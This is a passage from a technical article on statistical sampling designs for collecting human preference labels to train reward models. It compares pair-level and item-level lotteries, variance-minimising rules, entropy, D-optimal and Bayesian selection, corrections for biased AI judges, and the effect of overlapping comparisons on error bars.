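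For preferences, the lottery needs one draw ξ_ij and one probability π_ij for each pair. Let Q be the number of pairs in the pool, let y_ij be the rater's preference, and let ŷ_ij be the predicted one. The pair-level active loss is

L_pair(θ) = (1/Q) × Σ_{i<j} { ℓ_ij(θ; ŷ_ij) + (ξ_ij / π_ij) [ℓ_ij(θ; y_ij) − ℓ_ij(θ; ŷ_ij)] }.

The expected number of labels is the sum of π_ij over all pairs. With the logistic loss, each term reduces to the ordinary loss with a corrected label, as in the previous section. The formula no longer assumes that each response has its own label, so it allows cyclic preferences and noise specific to a pair. The error bars must still account for responses that appear in more than one pair.

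Sargent and colleagues use the same construction for their chatbot rankings, with an AI judge's predictions on a separate collection of prompts as the augmented part. Many votes involve the same chatbot, but this causes less trouble than shared responses do, because the list of chatbots is fixed and the prompts are new each time, whereas a reward model's responses are a random sample from a larger population. Their method estimates one score per chatbot and doesn't score individual responses, so it is not a reward model.

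The predicted part of either loss covers every pair in the pool, which can take a lot of computing. The census example has 80,000 people, which makes 3.2 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues needed 10 seconds to average over them directly, and 0.0055 seconds with a sorting shortcut that works for absolute differences. The logistic loss has no such exact shortcut, and training repeats the calculation at every step, so a team would average the predicted losses over a random sample of pairs.

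### Why drawing pairs is more precise

Item-level sampling is still possible with preference labels. A team can pick responses at random, ask raters to compare every pair among them, and weight each comparison by 1/(π_i π_j). The resulting estimate is still unbiased, but this method uses the labeling budget inefficiently.

In the earlier pool of 500 prompts with 10 responses each, raters can compare any two of the 5,000 responses. If an item-level lottery gives each response a 2% chance of selection, it selects about 100 responses, and comparing every pair of them takes about 5,000 judgements. A pair-level lottery that gives each of the 12.5 million pairs a 0.04% chance also takes about 5,000 judgements, but its pairs involve about 4,300 different responses. The number of judgements is much harder to predict with the item-level lottery, where its standard deviation is nearly 1,000, compared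 with about 70 for the pair-level lottery.

A hundred responses may be too few to train a reward model. The differences between 100 feature vectors span at most 99 dimensions, so even perfect labels on all 4,950 pairs can't determine the 4,096 weights in the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model.

Davy and colleagues prove that, for the same expected number of pairs, the best pair-level lottery never has a higher variance than any item-level lottery. They assume that the draws are independent and that the best probabilities don't exceed 1. Write ℓ_ij for the loss on a pair at some fixed θ. For a given pool, the variance of the item-level estimate is

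(1/Q²) × { Σ_{i<j} (1/(π_i π_j) − 1) ℓ_ij² + 2 Σ_i (1/π_i − 1) Σ_{j<k} ℓ_ij ℓ_ik },

where j and k in the last sum are items other than i. For the pair-level estimate it is

(1/Q²) × Σ_{i<j} (1/π_ij − 1) ℓ_ij².

If π_ij = π_i π_j, each pair keeps its chance of selection, and the expected number of judgements doesn't change. The pair-level variance then equals the part of the item-level variance that contains ℓ_ij². The other part, which comes from two pairs sharing item i, disappears. If the losses are at least zero, that part can't be negative, so switching to pair-level selection never increases the variance. Choosing the best values of π_ij can only reduce it further.

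An example with three items shows the effect. Suppose every pair has a loss of 1 and each item has a one-in-two chance of selection, so each pair has a one-in-four chance. Selecting items yields no pairs half of the time and all three pairs one time in eight, and the resulting estimate of the mean loss has a variance of 1.67. Selecting each pair independently with the same one-in-four chance lowers the variance to 1.

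Item-level sampling also can't target particular pairs freely, because each pair's probability is the product of its two responses' probabilities. Suppose a team mainly wants to compare A with B and C with D, each with probability 0.25. The probabilities of comparing A with C and B with D must then multiply to 0.25 × 0.25, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. A pair-level lottery can set both close to zero.

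The proof is about the estimated loss, but the precision of the trained weights depends on the gradient, which can be positive or negative. In a large pool, the shared-item part is still close to a sum of squares, each measuring how far a response's average gradient is from zero, so the advantage of drawing pairs usually carries over to training. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the label noise is independent, those average gradients are zero and this advantage disappears, but the shortage of different responses is still a problem.

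### How large the difference is

For example, 5,000 draws from a normal distribution with a true variance of 1 can be used to estimate that variance. Using all 4,950 pairs among 100 randomly chosen draws gives a standard error of about 0.14. Using 4,950 random pairs from all 5,000 draws gives 0.028, so the estimate's own variance is about 25 times smaller.

Davy and colleagues measured the difference on three collections where they could compute the loss on every pair. MovieLens, the closest of the three to preference data, contains film ratings, and the loss on two films depends on the share of viewers who rated one above the other. Cora is a network of scientific articles, and its loss is high when articles on the same topic look different or articles on different topics look alike. LFW is a set of face photographs, and its loss counts pairs of different people whom a face-recognition system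 would mistake for each other. For each collection of N items, they sampled N pairs and repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

| Collection | Items (N) | Items that supply N pairs under item-level sampling | Variance of item-level sampling relative to uniform pair sampling | Variance of uniform pair sampling relative to informed pair sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1,683 | about 58 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
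| Cora | 2,708 | about 74 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| LFW | 13,233 | about 163 | 76.8 | 1.2 |

Informed sampling gives higher probabilities to pairs that are likely to have a large loss, based on easily obtained background data. For films, these data are popularity and average rating. The gain depends on how well the data predict the loss, with correlations of 0.51 for MovieLens, 0.36 for Cora and 0.16 for LFW. Fixing the number of pairs in advance raises the gains to 3.8, 2.4 and 2.5, respectively. On all three collections, sampling pairs instead of items matters far more than using background data to choose which pairs to sample.

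LFW has the largest ratio of the three datasets, and its size is a likelier explanation than the one Davy and colleagues give. They link the advantage over item-level sampling to how unevenly the loss is spread over the pairs, but LFW's loss is the most even of the three. Item-level sampling gets N pairs from about √(2N) items, so its variance shrinks roughly like 1/√N. The variance of pair sampling shrinks like 1/N, so the ratio grows roughly like √N. These ratios leave out the variation between pools, which both methods share, so the ratio of total errors would be smaller.

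For training, as mentioned earlier, Davy and colleagues need only a number of pairs proportional to N to keep the full-pair rate. With N responses and cN labelled pairs, their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one has the form

(C₁/√c + C₂) × √(V/N),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and V measures how rich the class of models is. The C₁ part comes from the lottery and the C₂ part from the limited number of responses. For 5,000 responses, going from 5,000 to 20,000 judgements halves the lottery's part and leaves the other unchanged.

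Their proof needs a small repair because it treats the smallest pair probability as a constant. With cN labels spread over about N²/2 pairs, the average probability is 2c/N, which tends to zero. The proof checks the loss on a grid of parameter settings and divides the gap between grid points by the smallest probability. With grid spacing 1/√N, this term grows with N instead of shrinking. A finer spacing of N^(−3/2) fixes this. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the finer grid only multiplies the logarithm of the number of grid points by about three, so the rate is unchanged up to a logarithmic factor. The repair still requires that no pair's probability is a vanishing fraction of the average.

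### What each budget pays for

These results come from work with different costs in mind.

| Work | What the budget counts | What one unit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human labels | One item |
| Zrnic and Candès | Human labels | One independent unit |
| Davy and colleagues | Computed losses | One pair of items |
| Clémençon and colleagues | Computed losses | One pair of items |
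| Zhou and colleagues | Training steps | One pair of items |
| Sargent and colleagues | Human votes | One pair of chatbots on one prompt |

Preference labelling uses human judgements, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, but applies them to pairs, as Davy and colleagues do with computing time. The comparison between the two lotteries still holds, because the proof counts pairs, regardless of whether each takes a fraction of a second on a processor or a minute of a rater's time. The theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't carry over in the same way. Its covariance formula includes a lottery draw for each item but none for each pair, so it omits the error from leaving most pairs unlabelled, which is large at a budget of about N judgements.

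Zhou and colleagues assume that every label is already available, and use sampling only to decide which pairs a training algorithm processes next. Their guarantees cover any sampling scheme that depends on the data, and weaken as the scheme moves further from uniform. Their results are useful for saving computation after labelling, but don't reduce the number of judgements a team has to buy.

Item-level sampling makes more sense if raters rank several responses at once. A rater who ranks ten responses supplies 45 comparisons in one task, and the price probably rises much more slowly than the number of pairs, which brings the cost closer to that of item labels. Because the 45 comparisons share one rater's errors, a team that pays per ranking should treat the group of ten as the unit, give it one sampling probability, and treat the comparisons within it as correlated.

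## Which pairs to favour

With the right weights, any positive sampling probabilities keep the estimate centred on the target, so a team can choose the probabilities purely for precision. A short calculation gives the best choice, which differs from most rules used for reward models.

### The rule with the least variance

Let x_k be the gradient of pair k's score difference with respect to the model's weights. If the team trains only the final layer of a frozen network, x_k is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Let y′_k = ŷ_k + (ξ_k/π_k)(y_k − ŷ_k) be the corrected label from augmented weighting. In a large pool of Q pairs, the error in the fitted weights is approximately

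θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (1/Q) × Σ_k [y′_k − σ(d_k)] x_k,

where d_k is the score difference at θ* and H is the Hessian of the target risk, meaning its matrix of second derivatives at θ*.

For a given rater's answer, the only random part of y′_k is ξ_k/π_k, which has variance 1/π_k − 1. The lottery therefore adds

(1/Q²) × Σ_k (1/π_k − 1) × E[(y_k − ŷ_k)²] × ‖H⁻¹x_k‖²

to the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the weights. The rest of the variance comes from the pool and the raters. As *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* (2025) notes for logistic regression, the sampling design has no effect on that part. The formula has no cross terms because the draws are independent, even for pairs that share a response. Overlap changes the error bars but not the best probabilities.

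Write a_k for √E[(y_k − ŷ_k)²] × ‖H⁻¹x_k‖. The team wants to minimise the sum of a_k²/π_k while keeping the sum of the π_k equal to its budget b. Moving a little probability from pair j to pair k helps whenever a_k/π_k is larger than a_j/π_j. At the optimum no such move helps, so the ratio is the same for every pair:

π_k = b × a_k / Σ_j a_j.

Statisticians call a design that minimises the total variance of the weights A-optimal. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) points out that in large samples such a design also minimises their mean squared error. Zrnic and Candès derive the same kind of rule for a single weight, using the absolute value of one coordinate of H⁻¹x_k instead of the vector's length.

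### Label error and leverage

The factor √E[(y − ŷ)²] is the typical size of the label error. If raters prefer the first response with probability P, then

E[(y − ŷ)²] = P(1 − P) + (P − ŷ)².

The first term measures the raters' unpredictability, and the second measures the judge's error. With P = 0.9, the typical error is 0.30 if the judge also predicts 0.9, but 0.85 if it predicts 0.1, so the pair's sampling probability should be nearly three times as high in the second case. Teams should also use the judge's probability instead of its verdict. If raters prefer a response 60% of the time, a prediction of 0.6 gives a mean squared error of 0.24, while a prediction of 1 gives 0.40.

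The length of H⁻¹x measures how far an error on this pair would move the weights. A pair of responses with nearly the same features has a small x, so its label has little effect on them. Multiplying by H⁻¹ amplifies differences in features on which the pool has little information. Suppose a model has two features and H is diagonal, with entries 0.2 and 0.01. The length is 5 for a pair whose responses differ by one unit in only the first, better-covered feature, and 100 if they differ by one unit in only the second.

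A team can estimate both factors from a pilot sample, as in the item-level procedure. The second derivative of the logistic loss, σ(d)(1 − σ(d))xxᵀ, does not depend on the label, so the team can use the whole unlabelled pool to estimate H. With 4,096 final-layer weights, H has about 17 million entries, which is manageable.

Total variance depends on the units of the features. If a team multiplies one feature by 10, the variance of its weight falls by a factor of 100 and so counts for less in the rule. Features should therefore be on comparable scales. A team that cares about one particular comparison, with feature difference v, can avoid the problem by replacing ‖H⁻¹x‖ with |vᵀH⁻¹x|, which minimises the variance of the predicted score difference for that comparison.

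The same formula covers plain inverse probability weighting, with the model's own probability σ(d) in place of ŷ. Zhang, Ning and Ruppert derive this version for data whose labels are expensive in *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints* (2019). For logistic regression, their sampling probabilities are proportional to √(σ(d)(1 − σ(d))) × ‖H⁻¹x‖. They tested the method on 100,000 simulated records with 20 features, using 500 pilot labels. It had lower error than uniform sampling in all four simulated data sets, and in three it roughly matched a method that needs every label in advance.

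The rule assumes that the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the true mean squared error also contains (P − σ(d))², so the rule selects too few of the pairs that the model fits badly for labelling. The weighted estimate still converges to the right target, but it is less precise than it could be.

### Four pairs

Suppose a pool has four pairs and the expected budget is two labels. Suppose also that H is the identity matrix, so ‖H⁻¹x‖ is the length of the feature difference, and that the judge predicts the true preference probability.

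| Pair | Preference probability | Length of feature difference | Typical label error | Error × length | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Labellers are about equally likely to prefer either response in pair 3, but the responses are so similar that the label has little effect on the weights. In pair 4, labellers will almost certainly prefer one particular response, but the pair should still get as many labels as pair 2 because its responses differ so much. Labelling every pair with probability 0.5 would raise the total variance by 22%.

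The common advice to label close calls does not account for this effect of the features. In a reward model with a single feature, d = θx, so a close call also has a small feature difference. The product of label error and the length of the feature difference is largest at d ≈ 2.4, where raters prefer one response 92% of the time.

With a budget of three labels, the formula gives pair 1 a probability of 1.25. The team sets that probability to 1 and shares the remaining two labels among the other pairs in proportion to their scores, which gives probabilities of 0.86, 0.29 and 0.85. If another probability exceeded 1, the team would cap it too and solve again. Capping without redistributing the excess would leave the expected total at 2.75 labels, a shortfall that Wang, Zou and Wang (2022) point out in *Sampling with replacement vs Poisson sampling*. Wang and colleagues state their item-level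 rule with a simple cap, so their formula is exactly optimal only when no item reaches the cap.

*Improving optimal subsampling through stratification* shows that making the selections negatively correlated, instead of independent, lowers the variance further. The cube method of Chen and colleagues, which balances the estimated errors in the sample, works on a similar principle.

### Why an item's prediction error is the wrong score

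In the item-level framework of Wang and colleagues, one label affects every pair that contains the item. The best probability for item i is therefore proportional to

√E[ ‖H⁻¹(g(Z_i) − g_μ(Ẑ_i))‖² | X_i ],

where g and g_μ are, as before, the projected gradients from true and predicted labels. The rule has the same form as the pair-level one, with the error in the first-order projection in place of the error on a single pair.

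A large prediction error can leave the projection unchanged. Suppose actual and predicted incomes are both spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the target is the average absolute difference between two people's incomes. Someone who earns y differs from others by an average of (y² + (100 − y)²)/200. If the model predicts 40 for someone who earns 60, the error is 20, but the average difference is 26 either way. If it predicts 90 for someone who earns 100, the error is only 10, but the average difference rises from 41 to 50. Sampling by prediction error alone would favour the person who earns 60, whose label makes no difference to first order.

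With preference labels, a prediction error affects only one pair, and the gradient of the logistic loss is linear in the label. The right score for a pair therefore combines the plain error y − ŷ with the pair's leverage.

### Entropy and largest-difference sampling

Shen and colleagues describe several rules that researchers have used to choose pairs for reward models. Under each rule, humans label only the top-scoring pairs, so the others have no chance of selection.

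Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose labels the current model finds hardest to predict. The score is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where p is the predicted preference probability. If the predictions are right, the four pairs score 0.69, 0.33, 0.69 and 0.06, so entropy sampling picks pairs 1 and 3. It ignores the features, so it spends half of the budget on the two nearly identical responses in pair 3.

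Largest-difference sampling picks the pairs with the widest gap between predicted scores. The gaps are 0, 2.2, 0 and 4.6, so it picks pairs 2 and 4, which entropy sampling leaves out. It is meant to explore responses with very high or very low scores, which could help a team that only needs to find good responses. It isn't designed for precise estimates, and it would use most of the budget to confirm what the model already predicts.

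Neither score requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, but training on the selected pairs without weights finds the reward scores that best fit the pool only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

### D-optimal design and Bayesian disagreement

D-optimal design takes features into account. It starts from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a set of labels reveals about the weights:

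I = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) x_k x_kᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs. If the model is right, the inverse of this matrix is the approximate covariance of the fitted weights. A D-optimal set has the largest possible determinant of I, which gives the smallest confidence region by volume.

A-optimality minimises total variance and D-optimality minimises volume, so they can favour different designs. Suppose one design gives two uncorrelated weights variances of 1 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 0.2. A-optimality favours the first because its variances have the lower sum (2 against 4.2), while D-optimality favours the second because its variances have the lower product (0.8 against 1). D-optimality has the advantage that changing a feature's units doesn't change the chosen pairs.

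Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to the features in the last layer of the reward model, then retrain the whole network once the labels arrive. They prefer it to A-optimal design because it doesn't require inverting the information matrix. A variant adds the information from earlier labels, so that a new batch concentrates on what those labels left uncertain.

Searching every possible set of pairs would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead start with the whole pool and calculate how fast the determinant would fall if a pair's weight were reduced. They then keep the pairs that matter most. This amounts to ranking pairs by

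p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x,

with I computed from the whole pool. If I is proportional to the identity matrix, the ranking depends on p(1 − p)‖x‖², which is 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.089 for the four pairs. These are the squares of the A-optimal scores. D-optimal design picks pairs 1 and 2, with pair 4 very close behind. The shortcut has a weakness, because two near-copies of an informative pair both score highly, even though the second adds less once the first has a label.

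Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) selects the pairs whose labels would reveal the most about the model's parameters. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two plausible reward models both predict a 0.5 probability that a rater will prefer the first response. The uncertainty then comes from the raters rather than the parameters, and the score is 0. If one model predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the score is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. Entropy sampling scores both cases the same because it uses only the average prediction.

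When the remaining uncertainty is small, the BALD score is about half of p(1 − p) times the variance of the predicted score difference. BALD then ranks single pairs in the same order as the D-optimal criterion that includes past labels. Shen and colleagues explain this link by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. BatchBALD scores a batch of pairs together, so it can avoid choosing near-copies. Both D-optimal design and BALD calculate information under the assumption that the model is right.

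A Bayesian rule can also target the final ranking directly. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) ranks items such as student essays. Its knowledge-gradient rules pick the pair whose label should most improve a chosen objective, such as certainty about the ranking, after one update. In simulations, entropy-based selection recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise, but a knowledge-gradient rule did better at the highest noise level. Entropy is a more sensible selection criterion here than in reward modelling. Each item has its own score and no features beyond its identity, so every pair's feature difference has the same length and a pair like pair 3 cannot occur.

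### Settling the winner of every pair

Some teams only need to know which response in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, design a rule for that purpose. For each pair, the current data give an estimated score difference d̂ and a confidence interval from d̂ − D to d̂ + D. If the interval excludes zero, the likely winner is already clear, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

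D − |d̂|,

which is the amount by which the interval must shrink to exclude zero. It then updates the estimates and repeats the calculation.

If D is twice the length of the feature difference, the four pairs score 2, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.4, so the top two are pairs 1 and 4. If D falls below about 1.6 times the length, pair 3 overtakes pair 4. The rule therefore favours unfamiliar pairs at first and moves towards close calls as the estimates improve.

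Zhao and Jun compare their rule with one that always labels the pair with the widest interval. In their example, there are d pairs with unrelated features. One pair has a small true score difference, ε, and the rest have a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about d/ε² labels, and theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to about 10,000 and 200 labels.

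The saving depends on the goal and the assumptions. Zhao and Jun assume that the preference model is right and that no pair is an exact tie. Pairs 1 and 3 break the second assumption. They have no correct winner, so their intervals should keep including zero, and the rule could keep selecting them for labelling indefinitely. A team with many near-ties would spend much of its budget on distinctions that hardly matter to users.

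### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest way to make a deterministic rule compatible with weighting is to mix in a uniform share τ, as described earlier. With τ = 0.5 and two labels, the top two pairs each have a 0.75 probability of being labelled, and the other two each have a 0.25 probability. The table compares the total variance of the corrected estimate on the four pairs with the lowest possible value.

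| Rule | What it optimises | Score assumes a correct model | Top two pairs | Relative variance, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-minimising rule | Total variance of the weights | No | Drawn at random | 1.06 |
| Uniform sampling | Nothing | No | Drawn at random | 1.22 |
| Entropy | Unpredictability of the label | No | 1 and 3 | 1.48 |
| Largest difference | Gap between predicted scores | No | 2 and 4 | 1.78 |
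| D-optimal | Volume of the confidence region | Yes | 1 and 2 | 1.18 |
| Bayesian disagreement | Information about the weights | Yes | 1 and 2 | 1.18 |
| Near-tie | Certainty about winners | Yes | 1 and 4 | 1.19 |

The variance-minimising rule is best here by construction, but rules with other aims may serve those aims better. Still, entropy sampling and largest-difference sampling are both worse than uniform sampling once the weights are included.

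A bad score raises the variance much more when the uniform share is smaller. With τ = 0.1, the relative variance of entropy sampling rises from 1.48 to 5.4, because pairs 2 and 4 then have only a 5% chance of selection and a weight of 20. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates converge by using a similar method called ε-greedy exploration, in which the computer picks a pair at random with a small probability ε. If the model is wrong, the team must still weight the labels.

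Mixing a good rule with uniform sampling can increase the variance only by a limited amount. No probability in the mixture is below 1 − τ times its original value, so the sum of a_k²/π_k can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − τ). The sum is also at most 1/τ times its value under uniform sampling. With τ = 0.5, the variance is at most double that of either rule alone. On the four pairs, mixing the best rule with uniform sampling raises the variance by only 6%. Li and colleagues extend their search for the best mixture from averages to any convex loss. They use the same procedure, except that they estimate the size of the gradient error instead of the label error.

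Another option is to make each pair's probability proportional to its score, as Shen and colleagues suggest for the D-optimal ranking. After capping, this gives probabilities of 1, 0.48, 0.05 and 0.47, and a relative variance of 1.14. The same method works badly with entropy scores: pair 4 gets a probability of only 0.06, and the relative variance rises to 2.8.

The size of a score therefore matters as well as the ranking. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès round the judge's prediction to 0 or 1 and use a score proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the typical error of the rounded prediction is the square root of that smaller value. Their score makes a pair with p = 0.99 fifty times less likely to be labelled than one with p = 0.5, whereas the square root would make it only about seven times less likely. By default, they also mix in uniform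 sampling, which reduces the harm from this undersampling.

### Choosing pairs for a biased AI judge

An AI judge's errors can cancel over the whole pool but not in a selected subset. The toy reward model has one feature, whether a response contains a worked example. Suppose raters prefer the response with the worked example 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1, and don't care about length. The judge favours long answers, so it picks the response with the worked example 83% of the time when that response is longer and 63% when it is shorter.

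If each case makes up half of the pool, the judge's average is 73%, and training on its labels gives the right weight. If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the case where the worked example is in the longer response, the average rises to 79% and the fitted weight to 1.33, because the same judge's errors no longer balance.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give the general formula. Let δ be the judge's preference probability minus the raters' on a given pair, and let ω be how much more common that pair is in the selected data than in the pool. The bias in the average gradient, up to sign, is

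E[δx] + E[(ω − 1)δx],

with both averages taken over the pool. Even if the first term is zero, selection can make the second one large. Checking that the judge is calibrated isn't enough. Calibration means that among pairs where the judge says 70%, raters agree 70% of the time on average. It doesn't prevent the errors from lining up with particular features.

Augmented weighting avoids this problem because it uses the judge's predictions on the whole pool. Du and colleagues take a different approach. They model the judge's preference probability as

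σ(θᵀx + aᵀw),

where w describes features that sway the judge but not the raters, such as a difference in length, and a measures how strongly they do so. They estimate θ and a together from the judge's labels and a separate set of human labels.

The judge's labels then have to answer two questions at once. Write A for the apparent information about θ, D for the information about a, and C for the overlap between them. The information about θ that remains after allowing for the judge's bias is

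A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

In the toy example, let w be 1 if the response with the worked example is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and suppose the judge's labels are equally noisy in both cases. If every selected pair has w = 1, the labels contain no usable information about θ, because a preference for worked examples can't be distinguished from a preference for length. An even split between w = 1 and w = −1 keeps all of the apparent information, while an 80–20 split loses 36% of it.

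Du and colleagues choose the set of pairs that minimises

½ × trace(G × (A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ)⁻¹),

where A now also includes the information from the human labels. The matrix G gives more importance to errors in θ that would change which responses the chatbot prefers. If G were the identity matrix and the judge had no bias, this would be A-optimal design. The method picks a fixed set, so all other pairs have no chance of selection. Its guarantees rely on the Bradley-Terry model being right for the raters, and on w capturing the judge's bias.

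In practice, the team has to learn w from past comparisons that both humans and the judge have labelled. With n new judge labels and m past comparisons, the expected loss is approximately Φ/n + C_P/m, where Φ and C_P depend on the chosen pairs. A design with a smaller Φ can have a larger C_P. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, a design that allowed for the judge's bias did worse than one that ignored it when past data were scarce. The two were about equal when m was close to n, and the design that allowed for the bias was better by the time m reached 2n.

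Du and colleagues also tested the method on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 AI judges. They measured how far the choices implied by the learned scores fell short of those implied by a reference model fitted to human votes. With the method, this shortfall was 29% smaller than with an otherwise identical design that ignored the judge's bias, and 59% smaller than with random selection. But accuracy in predicting human choices barely differed, at 58.27% with the method, 58.21% with the design that ignored bias and 58.22% with random selection.

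The experiment used at most 512 new human labels and 1,024 judge labels, but learning the features took 8,575 past comparisons that don't count towards those budgets. At about a cent each, 1,024 judge labels cost around $10, and under the assumed model extra judge labels never reduce the information about θ. So most teams could have the judge label the whole pool and carefully select only the pairs that humans label.

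## Comparisons that share a response

When pairs share a response, the error bars can change, but the best sampling probabilities do not. Standard logistic regression software treats every labelled pair as separate evidence. If ten pairs all contain the same unusual response, they partly repeat one another, and the software's error bars may be too narrow. However, sharing a response has no effect on the error bars for the fitted weights if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and each label has its own independent noise.

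### How many independent pairs a prompt is worth

Take K independent responses to one fixed prompt, and suppose that a team labels every pair. Let z₂ be the variance of the loss on one pair, and let z₁ be the covariance between the losses on two pairs that share a response. The pair AB shares a response with 2(K−2) other pairs: K−2 that contain A and K−2 that contain B. Pairs with no response in common have zero covariance. The variance of the average loss is therefore

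[2(K−2) z₁ + z₂] / (K(K−1)/2).

If the pairs were independent, the variance would be z₂ divided by the number of pairs. Sharing responses between pairs multiplies this variance by 1 + 2(K−2)r, where r = z₁/z₂. Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the effective number of independent pairs.

Four responses make six pairs, and each pair overlaps with four others. If r = 1/4, the variance is (z₂ + z₂)/6 = z₂/3, so the six pairs give the same precision as three independent ones. r can be at most 1/2, because Hoeffding's decomposition splits z₂ into 2z₁ and the variance of a remainder, which can't be negative. If r = 1/2, the variance is (2z₂ + z₂)/6 = z₂/2, and the team would have had the same precision from comparing only A with B and C with D.

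The sample variance of normally distributed numbers, the earlier example of a U-statistic, has r = 1/4 exactly. Its K(K−1)/2 pairs give the same precision as K−1 independent pairs, which matches its K−1 degrees of freedom.

| Responses | Pairs | Effective pairs, r = 0.02 | Effective pairs, r = 1/4 | Effective pairs, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | 8 | 4.5 |
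| 100 | 4,950 | 1,006 | 99 | 50 |

For nine responses and r = 1/4, the true standard error is 2.1 times the one calculated by ignoring overlap. When results are averaged over many such prompts, a nominal 95% interval that ignores overlap would contain the true value only about 64% of the time. If some prompts are harder than others, coverage is even lower, because all 36 pairs also share the prompt.

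The same reasoning applies when raters label only some of the pairs. If every response appears in m labelled pairs, each pair overlaps with 2(m−1) others, and the factor is 1 + 2(m−1)r. Active selection can raise m sharply for a few responses. For example, largest-difference sampling repeatedly selects the responses with the highest and lowest scores.

### When overlap does no harm

The precision of the fitted weights depends on the gradient of the loss. For responses i and j, with score difference d_ij and feature difference x_ij, the gradient is

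[σ(d_ij) − y_ij] x_ij.

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is right, so that at the true weights raters prefer response i with probability σ(d_ij). Suppose also that each label has its own independent noise. The covariance between the gradients for the pairs AB and AC is the expected value of

[σ(d_AB) − y_AB] × [σ(d_AC) − y_AC] × x_AB x_ACᵀ.

When the three responses are fixed, each bracket averages zero, and so does the product of the brackets because the two labels are independent. This is true for any three responses, so z₁ = 0 for the gradient.

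The labels are still correlated across the data set, since a strong response wins most of its comparisons. But the model already predicts those wins, and each label enters the gradient only as its difference from the model's prediction. A large difference in one comparison doesn't make a large difference in another more likely.

The usual error bars follow in two steps. For fixed responses, a label has variance σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the covariance matrix of one pair's gradient is the average of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) x xᵀ. That is also the Hessian H of the expected loss. With n labelled pairs, the covariance of the fitted weights is approximately

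(1/n) × H⁻¹ × (gradient covariance) × H⁻¹ = (1/n) × H⁻¹ H H⁻¹ = H⁻¹/n,

which is the inverse Fisher information that logistic regression software uses for its error bars. If the team weights the labels by their sampling probabilities, the gradient covariance no longer equals H and the formula doesn't simplify in this way, but the overlap terms are still zero.

The result is less surprising if we treat the responses as fixed, because training the final layer of a frozen network is then an ordinary logistic regression with independent labels. Logistic regression does not require the rows of its feature table to be unrelated. Overlap does limit what we can learn from the labels, because x_AC always equals x_AB + x_BC, but the Fisher information already accounts for that.

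When z₁ = 0, the number of responses also stops limiting the precision of the weights, provided the responses are varied enough to determine them. Labelling more than a few pairs per response normally barely helps, but here each new label on the same responses keeps reducing the variance. Clémençon and colleagues point out that, in this situation, the average over all pairs of N items has an error of order 1/N, but an average over B randomly drawn pairs still has an error of order 1/√B. A team therefore gets the 1/N rate only if it labels a fixed fraction of all the pairs, which few teams could afford.

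Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) create overlap on purpose in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. They treat comparisons as links in a network. If raters have compared A with B and B with C, a reward model can infer how A compares with C by adding the two differences. They generate responses as a tree, so many share their opening text, and raters compare the finished responses. In their theory, this reduces the reward model's uncertainty by up to a factor of order log n / log log n for n comparisons. On three language tasks, their method won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines. The theory assumes the favourable case, in which every human judgement has its own logistic noise.

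### What breaks the exception

Misspecification is the most likely problem. Suppose the toy reward model can detect only whether a response has a worked example, and that worked examples hardly affect raters' choices, so its predictions are all close to 50%. Raters also care about accuracy, which the model can't detect. Half of the responses are accurate, with or without a worked example, and accurate ones beat inaccurate ones 70% of the time. An accurate response then wins more often than predicted against inaccurate opponents and about as often as predicted against accurate ones, so the surprises in its pairs tend to be in its favor.

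Let v be the variance of the worked-example feature. Accuracy moves a response's chance of winning up or down by 0.1, so z₁ = 0.1² × v = 0.01v. The variance of a label around 50% is 0.25 and the feature difference has variance 2v, so z₂ = 0.25 × 2v = 0.5v. This gives r = 0.02. As the table shows, this misfit hardly matters for four responses, but with 100 responses it makes the 4,950 comparisons only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

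Noise can also affect every comparison that includes a given response. A rater who wrongly thinks response A contains a mistake will mark it down against every opponent. A formatting fault on the rating page has the same effect. Checking pairwise win rates can't rule this out. If each response gets one random error from a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two errors is logistic, so every pair follows Bradley-Terry exactly even though labels that share a response are not independent.

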